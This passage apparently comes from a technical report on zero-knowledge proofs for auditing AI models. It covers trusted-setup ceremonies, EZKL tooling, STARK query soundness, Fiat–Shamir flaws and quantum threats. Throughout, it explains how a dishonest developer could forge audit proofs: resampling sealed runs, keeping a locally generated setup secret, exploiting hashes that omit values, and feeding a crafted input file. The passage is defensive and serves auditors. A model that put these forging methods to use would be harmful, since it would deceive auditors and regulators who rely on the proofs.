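The first three rows come from a benchmark by Zakharov and colleagues, who ran every system on the same 16-thread server. The ZKTorch row gives relative claims from the ZKTorch paper, the DeepProve rows come from Lim and Yong, and the last row is Liao and colleagues' own measurement on a GPU. The systems also don't all prove the same kind of statement. Bionetta's time of 14 seconds is for a model with public weights. Zakharov and colleagues estimate that the same model would take 270 seconds with private weights, which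 is still far less than EZKL's time.

In VRMaaS, opening the commitments to the weights, which uses the SRS, took 155 of the 206 seconds. These openings also show the auditor some values of the weight polynomials, so the system doesn't completely hide the weights from the auditor.

### Proving part of a 70-billion-parameter model

Lim and Yong tested the largest model in the table, but they proved only a sample of its computation. They split a run of the model into chunks, about two for each Transformer block, for a total of 27 for GPT-2, 47 for TinyLlama and 163 for Llama-2-70B. The prover first "seals" the run by committing to all the numbers that pass from one chunk to the next. Then the verifier picks some chunks at random, and the prover proves these and the two chunks that handle the prompt and the answer.

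Proving a smaller sample of chunks takes less time and produces a smaller proof. For one TinyLlama run, proving all 47 chunks took 1,256 seconds and produced a 26 MiB proof, while proving seven took 277 seconds and produced a 1.8 MiB proof. On a laptop, sealing a GPT-2 run and proving five of its chunks took 28 seconds. Proving time depends mostly on the weights and very little on the amount of text, so the prover can also save time by packing several requests into one run. Twelve short requests to TinyLlama took 182 seconds together, while one alone took 99 seconds.

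The 70B proof took 1,259 seconds to make and 46 seconds to check. Before making the proof, the computer spent more than five hours loading the weights and committing to them, then about 13.5 hours running the model in integer arithmetic and recording the result. The commitments can be reused for later requests, but each new request needs its own run.

A sample that small is unlikely to include a single false chunk. Three of the five chunks were picked at random from 161 candidates, so one false chunk among those candidates had a 1.9% chance (3 in 161) of being picked. Lim and Yong calculate that an auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault for an even chance of catching it, and 160 for a 95% chance. Requests packed into one run share a single sample, so they count as one audit.

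The benchmarks used a hash of the sealed commitments to choose the sample, so a dishonest prover could seal a false run, check which chunks were sampled, and try again until the sample missed the false ones. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. For a 70B model with one false chunk and three random picks, the first attempt would nearly always succeed. The auditor can prevent this by supplying a fresh random number after recording the seal and accepting only one seal for each request.

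A prover who knew τ could open the sealed commitments to any values, so even proving all 163 chunks wouldn't help the verifier.

In these experiments the prover could have known τ, because the code generated the parameters on the spot with a routine named `test_setup`. Lim and Yong state that such parameters aren't secure against whoever generated them, and that every measurement in the paper used them. They ask anyone who deploys the system to get parameters from an authenticated ceremony.

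The paper's proofs also contain no masking, so they may leak information about the weights, and they cover only the rounded model. TinyLlama's rounded version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time, so a proven test score would belong to a model that behaves somewhat differently from the one the developer trained.

### Test parameters in research prototypes

Using test parameters in a benchmark is reasonable because arithmetic with the point [τ²] takes the same time whether or not somebody knows τ. The measured times and proof sizes therefore also apply to a proper SRS of the same form and size. But if a developer publishes a proof file from such a prototype, an outsider learns nothing from the fact that it verifies.

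The program by Liang, Li and colleagues draws the secrets, computes the SRS and erases the secrets itself. An outsider can't confirm the erasure. The researchers acknowledge that this SRS is experimental, and say that anyone using the program in production should replace the commitment scheme with an audited one that has a stated setup ceremony.

A test routine can be even less secure. If it draws τ from a random number generator with a fixed seed, as programmers often do to make tests repeatable, anyone who reads the code can compute τ and forge proofs, not just the person who ran the setup.

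Test parameters can easily slip from a prototype into a product because the verifier still accepts honest proofs and rejects careless false ones. An auditor who receives a proving system from a developer should therefore trace the SRS to a named ceremony before looking at any proof.

### How an EZKL user gets an SRS

EZKL takes a model in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and turns it into a Halo2 circuit. EZKL's *Setup* documentation sets out the commands:

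1. `ezkl gen-settings` writes a file of default settings for the circuit, and `ezkl calibrate-settings` can then tune them for accuracy or for lower resource use.
2. `ezkl compile-circuit` turns the model into a circuit.
3. `ezkl get-srs` downloads the SRS.
4. `ezkl setup` reads the circuit and the SRS and writes two files, a key for the prover (`pk.key`) and a key for the verifier (`vk.key`).

The last command, `ezkl setup`, only derives the keys for one circuit from an existing SRS. It draws no secret, so it isn't a trusted setup despite its name. Anyone with the same circuit, settings and SRS can run it again to check the result. Users do have to trust the SRS file that `ezkl get-srs` fetched.

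EZKL also has a command called `gen-srs`, which makes a dummy SRS on the user's own machine. A dummy file has the same format as a real one, and EZKL will make and verify proofs with it. However, a single person with access to the machine could learn τ, whereas everyone who contributed to the ceremony would have had to collude to learn the τ behind a downloaded SRS.

An auditor therefore shouldn't accept the SRS and `vk.key` from the developer. A developer could generate the SRS locally, keep τ, and hand over files that look normal. The auditor should get the SRS independently, run `ezkl setup` on the agreed circuit, and verify proofs only against the `vk.key` it produces.

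Third parties often handle an SRS between the ceremony and the download. *KZG Trusted Setup*, a page by the blockchain company Axiom, describes a typical case. Axiom converted the output of an existing ceremony, the Perpetual Powers of Tau, from the format for Groth16 tools to the one for Halo2. To save time, it converted only the first 2²⁵ powers, about 34 million. It published files for each size from 2¹⁵ to 2²⁵, along with its conversion code and the exact commands. Users can repeat the conversion from the original ceremony file and compare the results, so they don't have to trust Axiom.

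The size of the SRS a user needs depends on the circuit. Halo2 lays out a computation as a table and commits to each column as one polynomial, so the SRS must have at least as many powers as the table has rows. Spreading a model over more columns allows a smaller SRS, but the prover must then commit to more polynomials.

### When retraining forces a new setup

Developers often change their models, and Groth16 requires a new phase 2 of the setup for every changed circuit. Whether retraining changes the circuit depends on how the designer encoded the weights in it.

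Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ + 5x₂, and the result is the left input of some multiplication. If the weights 3 and 5 are constants of the circuit, they become values of the polynomials u₁ and u₂, which record where x₁ and x₂ enter as left inputs. The SRS contains those polynomials in its bundles for private values, such as

K₁ = [(βu₁(τ) + αv₁(τ) + w₁(τ))/δ].

If retraining turns the 3 into a 4, u₁ changes and K₁ is wrong. Anyone can compute the new numerator in hidden form from the output of phase 1. But only someone who knows δ can divide it by δ, and the participants in phase 2 should have erased their shares of δ. So they have to run phase 2 again with a new δ, though phase 1 stays valid.

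The designer can instead make the weights private inputs, a and b, and have the circuit compute a·x₁ and b·x₂. The circuit then specifies only that a multiplies x₁, not the value of a, so retraining doesn't change the SRS. To prevent the prover from substituting other weights, the circuit also hashes a and b and compares the result with a public commitment. After retraining, the developer publishes a new commitment and keeps using the same keys.

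The second design takes much more computation to prove. In Groth16, multiplying two private values adds one constraint, the unit of circuit size, while multiplying a private value by a constant adds none. Zakharov and colleagues give the example of a layer with 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs. Its matrix multiplication needs about 200,000 constraints with variable weights. With constant weights it needs none, so the whole layer needs only about 3,700, for its nonlinear part. For ResNet18, constant weights cut the circuit from 37.9 million constraints to 1.2 million.

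Bionetta uses constant weights throughout and accepts that this requires public weights and a setup after training. It is intended for a phone that proves something about its owner's face to a blockchain, using a secret photo and a public network. The design cannot be used to audit a secret model, however efficient it is, because everyone who checks phase 2 would need the circuit, which contains the weights.

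Bionetta's proof system, UltraGroth, also complicates phase 2. It splits the private values into two rounds, each with its own secret, δ₀ and δ₁, and replaces the point C of a Groth16 proof with two points, C₀ and C₁. The usual tools for phase 2 update a single δ, so participants would need modified software that updates both. The extra secret doesn't add protection, because a forger who knows only δ₁ can choose C₀ freely, compute the hash that depends on it, and then solve the verifier's equation for C₁.

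Even when the weights are private inputs, a Groth16 circuit fixes the layers, the scoring rule and the length of the model's input. It may also fix the scale factors used to round the weights and activations to integers. If it does, a developer who recalibrates them after retraining changes the circuit and needs a new phase 2, even though the architecture is the same. It is safer to make the scale factors inputs too, or to choose values that leave enough room for later versions of the model.

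Another way to avoid repeated setups is to use Groth16 only for a small outer circuit, as Liao and colleagues do in VRMaaS. The commitment to the weights is one of the public values, so a retrained model of the same shape needs a new commitment but not a new outer circuit. However, the outer circuit doesn't check the complete inner proof, so the auditor still has to do that separately.

### What the participants see

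A phase 2 participant needs the circuit to check that the SRS matches it. For an AI model, the circuit reveals much of the architecture, including the number of layers, their widths and the type of attention. South and colleagues' audits already reveal the general architecture to the auditor, but phase 2 also reveals it to every participant and to everyone who later checks the transcript. This may be a serious objection if the participants are rival developers.

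Participants in a universal setup learn nothing about any model, because they do their work before anyone has chosen a circuit. The developer shows the circuit only to the auditor, who uses it to derive the verification key. For developers who keep their architecture secret, this is probably a better reason to choose a universal setup than needing fewer ceremonies.

### How many powers a large model needs

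Lim and Yong, Liao and colleagues, and Axiom's files all use the curve BN254, on which a point has two 32-byte coordinates. An SRS with 2²⁸ powers, the full size of the ceremony file that Axiom converted, therefore takes 268,435,456 × 64 bytes, or about 17 GB. That is a large download but an ordinary amount of memory for a server, and only the prover needs the whole SRS.

A typical large weight matrix in a 70B model has 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns, or about 235 million entries. One polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients can hold it, even in schemes that round each side up to a power of two, since 2¹³ × 2¹⁵ = 2²⁸.

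Committing to all 70 billion of the model's weights in one polynomial would require more than 2³⁶ powers, since 2³⁶ is about 68.7 billion. An SRS with the next power of two, 2³⁷, would take up 8.8 terabytes. Developers don't need an SRS this large, because they can commit to each matrix separately and reuse the same powers. This produces a list of some hundreds of commitments, and a hash of the list can serve as the short public value for the model.

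Lim and Yong's program loads one matrix at a time, converts it to field elements, commits to it and discards it before loading the next. Stored as 32-byte field elements, all 70 billion weights would take up 2.24 TB. Processing them in batches needed about 60 GB.

Splitting a matrix into smaller pieces allows a smaller SRS. If the developer committed to each row of the example matrix separately, 2¹⁵ powers (2 MB) would be enough, but this would take 8,192 commitments instead of one, and the verifier would have more to process. Larger matrices may have to be split anyway. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 8,192 has an embedding matrix of over a billion entries, which needs four polynomials of size 2²⁸.

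Groth16 leaves less freedom, because its SRS has to cover the whole circuit at once. ResNet18 with private weights has 37.9 million constraints and needs a phase 1 of size 2²⁶. TinyLlama multiplies about a billion weights for every token. With one constraint per multiplication, a single token would need a circuit nearly four times the size that a phase 1 of size 2²⁸ allows. Plain Groth16 is therefore a poor fit for language models, although a designer can check matrix products with fewer constraints or split the computation into several proofs.

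The SRS must also be the right type. GKR-style systems treat a matrix as a multilinear polynomial, which has many variables, each appearing only to the first power. The version of KZG that Liang, Li and colleagues use handles such polynomials directly, with a separate secret for each variable. For 28 variables, the SRS is generated from 28 secrets and has 2²⁹ − 1 points in the main group. Each point takes 48 bytes on their curve, BLS12-381, so these points take up about 26 GB. The powers of a single τ don't contain these points, so the developer can't reuse the output of a powers-of-tau ceremony and would have to arrange a new ceremony.

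HyperKZG and the similar method called Gemini in VRMaaS need only ordinary powers of tau because they use folding. For example, a verifier might want f(2,3), where f is a polynomial in two variables with f(0,0) = 3, f(1,0) = 5, f(0,1) = 2 and f(1,1) = 7.

1. The prover commits to the list 3, 5, 2, 7 as the coefficients of a polynomial in one variable.
2. To set the first variable to 2, the prover folds each pair: 3 + 2·(5 − 3) = 7 and 2 + 2·(7 − 2) = 12. The prover commits to the shorter list 7, 12.
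3. To set the second variable to 3, the prover folds again: 7 + 3·(12 − 7) = 22, which is f(2,3).

Ordinary KZG openings at random points then show that each list is a correct folding of the one before. The first list is the longest, so an SRS with as many powers as the matrix has entries, rounded up, is enough. A developer who wants to use an existing ceremony should therefore prefer this kind of scheme and check that it uses the same curve as the ceremony, since a system built on BLS12-381 cannot use points on BN254.

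## Proof systems without a secret setup and what they assume instead

Developers can avoid a ceremony by using a transparent proof system. STARKs rely only on hash functions. Bulletproofs and Hyrax use elliptic curves, as KZG does, but derive their curve points from a public string. zkCNN, zkGPT and zkLLM use Hyrax.

### How a STARK encodes a computation

STARK stands for scalable transparent argument of knowledge. The prover starts from an execution trace, a table with one row for each step of the computation and one column for each value the computation tracks. Suppose the computation starts with 2 and squares it three times, modulo 17. The trace has a single column with the values 2, 4, 16 and 1. The last value is 1 because 16² = 256, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17.

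The prover labels the four rows 1, 4, 16 and 13, which are successive powers of 4 modulo 17, and finds the polynomial of degree at most 3 that takes the trace value at each label:

f(x) = 10 + 2x + 16x² + 8x³.

With these labels, the row after x is always 4x. The rule that each row is the square of the one before therefore becomes f(4x) = f(x)² at x = 1, 4 and 16, which holds exactly when

f(4x) − f(x)² = q(x)·(x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 16)

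for some polynomial q. If any row broke the rule, the division would leave a remainder and there would be no such q. Two similar conditions fix the ends of the trace: x − 1 must divide f(x) − 2, and x − 13 must divide f(x) − 1.

A KZG-based proof works in much the same way up to this point, but its commitment is different. A STARK prover evaluates f and q at more points than the trace has rows, here the eight points 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 and 14. It then puts the values into a hash tree by hashing each value and repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, which is the commitment. To reveal one value, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the commitment. The prover sends three hashes for a table of eight values and 31 for a table of two billion.

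The verifier can now check the rule at a random point, say x = 3. The prover reveals f(3) = 2, f(12) = 12 and q(3) = 16. The left side is 12 − 2² = 8, and the right side is 16·2·(−1)·(−13) = 416, which also leaves 8 modulo 17. (In practice, many systems make this check at a random point outside the committed table.)

A cheating prover could pass this check by filling the table for q with whatever number balances the equation at each point. Those numbers would almost never lie on a polynomial of degree 3, so the verifier also has to test the degree, without reading the whole table.

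### The folding test

FRI, the test that STARKs use for this, halves the polynomial again and again until only a constant is left. The prover first separates the even and odd powers of f:

f(x) = (10 + 16x²) + x·(2 + 8x²).

The verifier sends a random number, say 3, and the prover uses it to combine the two brackets into a shorter polynomial in y = x²:

g(y) = (10 + 16y) + 3·(2 + 8y) = 16 + 6y.

The eight points have only four different squares, so the table for g is half as long. The prover commits to it with a new hash tree. Folding g with a second random number, say 5, gives 16 + 5·6 = 46, which is 12 modulo 17. The prover sends this constant openly.

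The verifier then makes spot checks, called queries. For the query x = 3, the prover reveals f(3) = 2 and f(−3) = f(14) = 0. Half their sum is 1, which is the value of the first bracket. Their difference divided by 2·3 is 1/3, or 6 modulo 17, which is the value of the second bracket. So g(9) should be 1 + 3·6 = 19, or 2 modulo 17, and the prover must show that the table for g contains this value at 9. The same calculation on g(9) = 2 and g(−9) = g(8) = 13 gives the final constant, 12.

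If the first table is far from every polynomial of degree 3, folding almost never brings it closer to a low-degree polynomial. The prover can then reach a constant only by writing false entries into a later table, and a query might check any of those entries.

### How many queries are enough

A table with more entries than the polynomial has coefficients is a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code. The code's rate, ρ, is the ratio of coefficients to entries, which is 4/8 in the example. A rate of 1/8 is more typical and makes cheating easier to catch, because two different polynomials agree on a smaller share of the table.

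Suppose no polynomial of the allowed degree agrees with a cheater's table on more than a fraction *a* of the entries. One query misses the fault with probability about *a*, and s independent queries all miss it with probability aˢ. Mathematicians have proved that the test behaves this way for *a* down to about √ρ. At rate 1/8, √ρ is 2⁻¹·⁵, so 80 queries leave an error of 2⁻¹²⁰. (The folding step adds a further error, which designers keep small by drawing the random numbers from a large enough field.)

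Many designers assumed that the test works just as well for values of *a* down to ρ. Each query would then add three bits of security instead of one and a half, and 40 queries would reduce the error to 2⁻¹²⁰. Without that conjecture, the proven error for 40 queries is only 2⁻⁶⁰, which doesn't rule out forgery by someone who can make a billion billion attempts.

In November 2025, Diamond and Gruen, and separately Crites and Stewart, disproved the strongest form of the conjecture, which extends to ρ. Their counterexamples lie close to that limit and don't provide a way to forge a proof in a deployed system. Weaker versions, which stop somewhat short of ρ, remained open. These results pushed designers towards parameters whose security they can prove. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation set a target of 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026 for the provers it hopes to use. An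 auditor can also ask for provable security by requiring the developer to calculate the number of queries from the proven rate. In the example, this doubles the number of queries and roughly doubles the size of the proof.

### Curve points that nobody chose

Bulletproofs and Hyrax commit to a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ with the point

C = a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + … + aₙGₙ,

usually adding a random multiple of one more point to hide the list. The commitment is binding only if nobody knows how the points G₁, …, Gₙ relate to each other. If someone knew that G₂ = 5G₁, they could commit to (3, 4) with 3G₁ + 4G₂ = 23G₁ and later claim that the list was (8, 3), since 8G₁ + 3G₂ is also 23G₁.

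To make sure nobody knows such a relation, designers take a public string, such as the name of the system, add a counter, hash the result and use the hash as the x-coordinate of a point. About half of possible x-coordinates belong to a point on the curve, and the procedure skips the others. Anyone can rerun it and get the same points. Even the person who chose the string doesn't know the relations between the points, because the hash produces a coordinate and not a multiple of some known point. Trying a million strings wouldn't help them, since finding a relation between any two of the points means solving a discrete logarithm.

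Dual EC, a random number generator built on two suspect points P and Q, shows what can go wrong without such a procedure. In each round, it uses a secret number t to output most of the x-coordinate of tQ, and the x-coordinate of tP becomes the next t. Someone who knows the number s for which P = sQ can guess the few missing bits of the output, reconstruct tQ and multiply it by s. The result is s·tQ = tP, which reveals the next t and therefore every later output. The standard gave only the coordinates of Q, with no string from which others could derive it, so outsiders could not tell whether the National Security Agency knew s. If the agency had obtained Q by hashing a public string, there would have been no basis for this suspicion.

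In Hyrax, the prover arranges N numbers in a square and commits to each row separately, and the verifier combines the √N row commitments with weights that depend on the evaluation point. In Bulletproofs, the prover makes a single commitment and opens it by repeatedly folding the list in half, much as in FRI, sending two group elements each time. The verifier must fold the generators G₁, …, Gₙ in the same way, so verification takes time proportional to the length of the list.

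### What transparency costs

The table compares the schemes for one weight matrix with 2²⁸ entries, about the size of a large matrix in a 70B model. The figures are calculated at 32 bytes for each point, number or hash. Those for FRI are calculated using rate 1/8 and 80 queries, and its proof size includes only the hashes.

| Scheme | Setup secret | Commitment | Proof of one value | Verifier's main work |
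|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | yes | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 2 pairings |
| Bulletproofs | none | 32 bytes | 1.9 KB | 268 million point multiplications |
| Hyrax | none | 524 KB | 524 KB | 33,000 point multiplications |
| FRI | none | 32 bytes | 1.2 MB | 37,000 hashes |

Implementers can make the FRI proof several times smaller by folding more than once between commitments and sending shared hashes only once. Even then, it is thousands of times larger than a KZG opening or a complete Groth16 proof, but a laptop can compute 37,000 hashes in a fraction of a second.

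In measured proofs about AI models, the choice of commitment scheme affects proof size less than these figures suggest. zkCNN's Hyrax proof was smaller than EZKL's KZG-based one, though for a different image classifier, and Lim and Yong's proof for TinyLlama was 26 MiB with a KZG-type scheme. An auditor who can handle a 26 MiB file has little reason to demand a trusted setup to save a megabyte.

Proving time is harder to compare. A FRI prover avoids slow curve arithmetic and can use a small field, which suits rounded weights, but it must hash a table several times as long as the polynomial. In Liao and colleagues' VRMaaS, the KZG openings took three quarters of the proving time, so a faster commitment scheme could shorten proving considerably. Neither they nor Lim and Yong timed a hash-based scheme on the same model.

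### A hash in place of the verifier

A STARK relies on its hash function to make its hash trees binding, which holds only if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. For SHA-256, this is about as safe as any assumption in cryptography. But many provers use newer functions such as Poseidon, which need less computation inside a circuit and which cryptanalysts have studied for less time.

The prover also uses the hash function to replace the verifier's random challenges with hashes of everything sent so far. This step is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Hyrax, Bulletproofs and PLONK with KZG also need it, so switching from KZG to FRI removes the setup secret without adding Fiat–Shamir as an assumption. Plain Groth16 does not need the transform, because its setup has already fixed the random point τ.

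Proofs that the Fiat–Shamir transform is secure treat the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash function is. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov exploited this gap to attack a class of GKR-based protocols in practical use, and their attack works whichever concrete hash function the designer picks (Fenzi, 2026, *How to prove more false statements*). The attacker proves a statement about a circuit that itself computes the Fiat–Shamir hash. Such a circuit can work out the verifier's "random" question in advance and produce a wrong output that gives the right answer to that one question.

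Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, said the attack still works only in highly contrived situations, but that it makes general security proofs for the transform impossible. The attack applies to ordinary protocols but requires a very peculiar circuit. A year later, Fenzi extended it to systems that generate the circuit by running a program, including variants of Spartan and Aurora, two well-known proof systems. An attacker who controls the program can break soundness if the conversion from program to circuit is expressive enough. Fenzi also proved that a simple change, deriving the first challenge from a hash of the generated circuit instead of a hash of the program, restores the security of the underlying protocol.

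This matters for audits in which the developer writes the circuit. A neural network doesn't need to compute the proof system's challenges, but an audit circuit often contains a hash function to tie the weights to a public commitment, so finding one wouldn't look suspicious. The auditor should generate the circuit independently from the agreed architecture and scoring rule, and find out the purpose of every hash in it.

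### Values left out of the hash

Programming mistakes in the Fiat–Shamir step are a more immediate danger. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik describe one such mistake, which they found in six systems while working at the security company OtterSec. Most are zkVMs, which prove the correct execution of an ordinary program instead of a custom circuit. In all six, the code left some value out of the hash, so the prover could choose that value after seeing the challenges.

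Suppose the verifier's last check is 3H + 5 = 11, where H is a value from the prover and the numbers 3 and 5 depend on the challenges. If the challenges come from a hash that includes H, changing H changes the 3 and the 5 unpredictably. If the hash omits H, a forger can compute the challenges first and then solve for H = 2. Real attacks required solving anywhere from one equation to a small system of equations. Sheoran and Wik used this method to forge proofs of counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem.

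One of the six was Expander, the GKR prover that zkPyTorch uses. Its code left the public inputs out of the hash, so a forger could pick a false output and adjust other public inputs until the check passed. The developers of the six systems fixed the bugs between October 2025 and March 2026, usually with one or two lines of code. Sheoran and Wik think the mistake is common partly because academic papers describe the interactive version of a protocol and leave programmers to decide what goes into the hash. Ordinary tests miss the mistake because they run an honest prover.

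Systems with a trusted setup also contain such bugs, so the bugs are not a reason to prefer one. In a separate review, the same two researchers found that the Dusk blockchain's PLONK verifier didn't check four of the prover's polynomial commitments, which made it possible to create coins from nothing.

### A valid proof about a faulty program

Even a flawless proof system only shows that a program accepted its input. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google and several other institutions announced more efficient quantum circuits for attacking elliptic curves. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), they kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. Their Rust program ran a secret circuit on about nine thousand random inputs, checked the answers and counted the circuit's resources. They then used a zkVM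 called SP1 to prove that the program had accepted the circuit.

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a fake result that appeared to be better. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the Rust program counted Toffoli gates, which account for most of the resources such an attack needs, but read the circuit file without checking that the operation codes were valid. A carefully chosen invalid code made the processor perform the gate without counting it. The program also let one qubit serve as both inputs and the output of a gate, which reset the qubit to zero, something no reversible quantum gate can do.

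The forgers claimed a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, compared with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for the smaller of Google's circuits. Their forged proof passed Google's unpatched verifier under the same verification key as the genuine proofs. They didn't need a setup secret or a flaw in SP1. Google's researchers corrected the program, and Trail of Bits agrees that the bugs don't affect the scientific claims.

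A program that scores an AI model using a secret weights file has the same weakness, since the developer controls the file and the auditor never sees it. Trail of Bits suspects that the Google team switched off the safety checks to save proving time, and developers of AI proofs are under the same pressure. The auditor should review the scoring program as if every private input came from an attacker.

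### How wrapping brings the setup back

SP1 is built on STARKs, but the proof Google published was a Groth16 proof. According to L2BEAT's *The trusted setups framework for ZK Catalog*, almost every proving system in use on Ethereum depends on a trusted setup in practice, because provers such as SP1, Risc0 and Boojum wrap their STARKs in a SNARK before sending the proof to the blockchain. Starkware's Stone is an exception.

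To wrap a STARK, the prover builds a Groth16 or KZG-based circuit that runs the STARK verifier's checks, recomputing the hash paths and checking the folds. The STARK becomes a private input, and the public values are the program's identity and its output. The resulting proof is a few hundred bytes long and proves that a valid STARK exists. Someone with the outer system's setup secret can forge this proof without a STARK, so the transparency of the inner proof no longer protects the verifier. L2BEAT therefore rates a chain of proof systems by its weakest setup. In comparing the setups behind two of these wrappers, it gave Risc0's its best rating and SP1's its worst, because SP1's developers had run theirs privately with too few contributions.

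As in VRMaaS, retraining the model doesn't require a new phase 2. Here, changing the scoring rule doesn't require one either, because the outer circuit checks the zkVM's verifier rather than any particular program. A new phase 2 is needed only if that verifier changes.

An auditor with a normal computer can ask for the unwrapped STARK. Before sharing it, the developer should confirm that it is zero-knowledge, because in some systems only the wrapper hides the private inputs.

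### Quantum computers and the setup secret

A large quantum computer could recover the setup secret of any KZG or Groth16 system, even if the ceremony was honest, because Shor's algorithm solves discrete logarithms and the SRS contains both G and [τ]. Babbush and colleagues call this an on-setup attack. The attacker runs the quantum computation once, using only public parameters, and can then forge proofs on an ordinary computer. They could also sell τ to people without a quantum computer. In Groth16, the verification key contains [δ], so one run on that key is enough to forge proofs for its circuit.

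Adding contributions to the SRS doesn't help, since the attacker can take the logarithm of the new [τ] just as easily. A slow machine that needs days for the calculation is enough, because an SRS stays public for years, whereas someone trying to steal a Bitcoin payment in transit has only minutes.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that the attack on secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses for signatures, takes either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit made of many physical ones. On superconducting hardware with an error rate of one in a thousand, they expect the attack to need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take 18 to 23 minutes. They made no detailed estimate for the curves used in SNARKs, but they expect BN254 to require only moderately more resources. BLS12-381 has longer coordinates,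 which make some registers 50% larger, but Babbush and colleagues still expect the first machines that can break secp256k1 to be able to break it too.

Trail of Bits' forgery had made the original proof poor evidence for these figures. Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version in April, and other researchers soon confirmed the figures without relying on any proof. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) gives open circuits of about the same size, with slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Eigen Labs then turned Google's checking program into a public contest. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that more than 100 people took part and, in two months, cut the product of qubits and Toffoli gates for one point addition by 86%.

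The contest result overstates the progress on a complete attack. According to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), the paper on the contest, adapting one of the contest's circuits for Shor's algorithm adds 11 qubits and about 30% more Toffoli gates. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, had to repair another of the circuits, and say that differences in accounting prevent a formal ranking against Google's. For the whole attack, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, use as their baseline a published design with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates, which should succeed in about 86% of attempts. This design needs 44% fewer gates than Google's estimate of eight months earlier and nearly the same number of qubits. Guang and colleagues also show how to split the work into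 102 smaller runs of 11.9 million gates each, which tolerate more errors but take far more computing in total.

Estimates of the hardware vary more widely because they depend on machines that don't exist yet. InternetUA's *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (2026) reports an October estimate by the French company Alice & Bob of 29,600 physical qubits and 62 minutes, which assumes that the company's special type of qubit has no bit flips. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits and today's largest machines have a few thousand, according to finanzen.net's *Bitcoin und Quantencomputer*.

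A quantum computer would also break transparent systems based on discrete logarithms. It could find the relation between two hashed generators, and anyone who knew that relation could open a commitment to a value other than the original. Babbush and colleagues list Bulletproofs among the protocols open to an on-setup attack, and Hyrax relies on the same kind of commitment. The attack breaks binding, but the weights inside a properly masked commitment would stay hidden.

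STARKs and other hash-based proofs should remain secure against quantum computers. Grover's algorithm, the known quantum method for searching through hashes, offers only a modest speed-up, and Babbush and colleagues argue that, for Bitcoin mining, the overhead of error correction would cancel nearly all of that speed-up. A STARK wrapped in Groth16 is as vulnerable as any other Groth16 proof, so a developer who expects to rely on the proof in ten years should keep the unwrapped version.

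### A live verifier

If the proof only has to convince one auditor, the developer and auditor can leave out both the setup secret and the Fiat–Shamir hash. The developer commits to the tables, and the auditor replies with random numbers as challenges, as in the folding example. A cheating developer can't compute these challenges in advance, so none of the Fiat–Shamir attacks apply.

A live auditor also allows a shorter proof. A forger working alone with a hash function can retry billions of times unnoticed, but with an auditor the forger gets only one attempt, and the auditor sees it if it fails. An error of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, is therefore small enough with an auditor. At rate 1/8 this takes 27 queries at the proven rate, instead of 80.

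The result convinces only the auditor, because the auditor and the developer could have agreed on the challenges beforehand. An SRS that the auditor made alone has the same limitation. A regulator who doubts the auditor has to send its own challenges or toss coins jointly with the auditor in a way that neither controls. The developer also has to be online for every new verifier.

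## How to run a setup ceremony, step by step

If one auditor makes an SRS alone, nobody else has reason to trust it. Parties who don't trust each other can instead make one together in a ceremony, where each adds a secret number. Someone would then need all of these numbers to forge a proof.

### The procedure

1. The organiser chooses the curve, the number of powers and the software, and announces them before anyone contributes.
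2. The organiser publishes a starting string for τ = 1. All its points are the generator G, so it contains no secret yet.
3. The first participant downloads the string, checks it and draws a random number s.
4. The participant multiplies [τ] by s, [τ²] by s², [τ³] by s³ and so on. The result is a string for the secret sτ.
5. The participant publishes the new string with a short correctness proof and erases s.
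6. The organiser verifies the contribution and passes the new string to the next participant, who repeats steps 3 to 5.
7. After the last contribution, the organiser closes the ceremony and publishes the final string and the transcript, which contains every correctness proof.

The number of powers depends on the proof system as well as the model. Buterin's *How do trusted setups work?* (2022) explains that some protocols need only [τ] in the second curve group, while others need long lists in both groups. Groth16 needs about twice as many powers as the circuit has constraints, because the product h(x)·t(x) has twice the degree of the circuit's own polynomials. Perpetual Powers of Tau, the ceremony whose output Axiom converted, is therefore meant to produce over 530 million powers for circuits of over 260 million constraints, according to Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Perpetual Powers of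 Tau Project* (2023).

In step 5, no check can show that s was random or that the participant erased it. According to *On-Chain Trusted Setup Ceremony* by Nikolaenko and Ragsdale, careful participants buy a new computer, remove its network cards and run it at an undisclosed place inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. They feed its random number generator with keystrokes or video, and burn the machine afterwards.

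If every participant runs the same program, one bug can leak every secret, and the ceremony is then no safer with a thousand participants than with one. Buterin therefore recommends that participants use several independently written programs on different operating systems.

### Three participants

Suppose three participants draw the secrets 4, 9 and 31, and the string contains only [τ] and [τ²]. Modulo 101, the hidden numbers develop like this:

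| Contribution | s | s² | τ | τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting string | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| First participant | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Second participant | 9 | 81 | 36 | 84 |
| Third participant | 31 | 52 | 5 | 25 |

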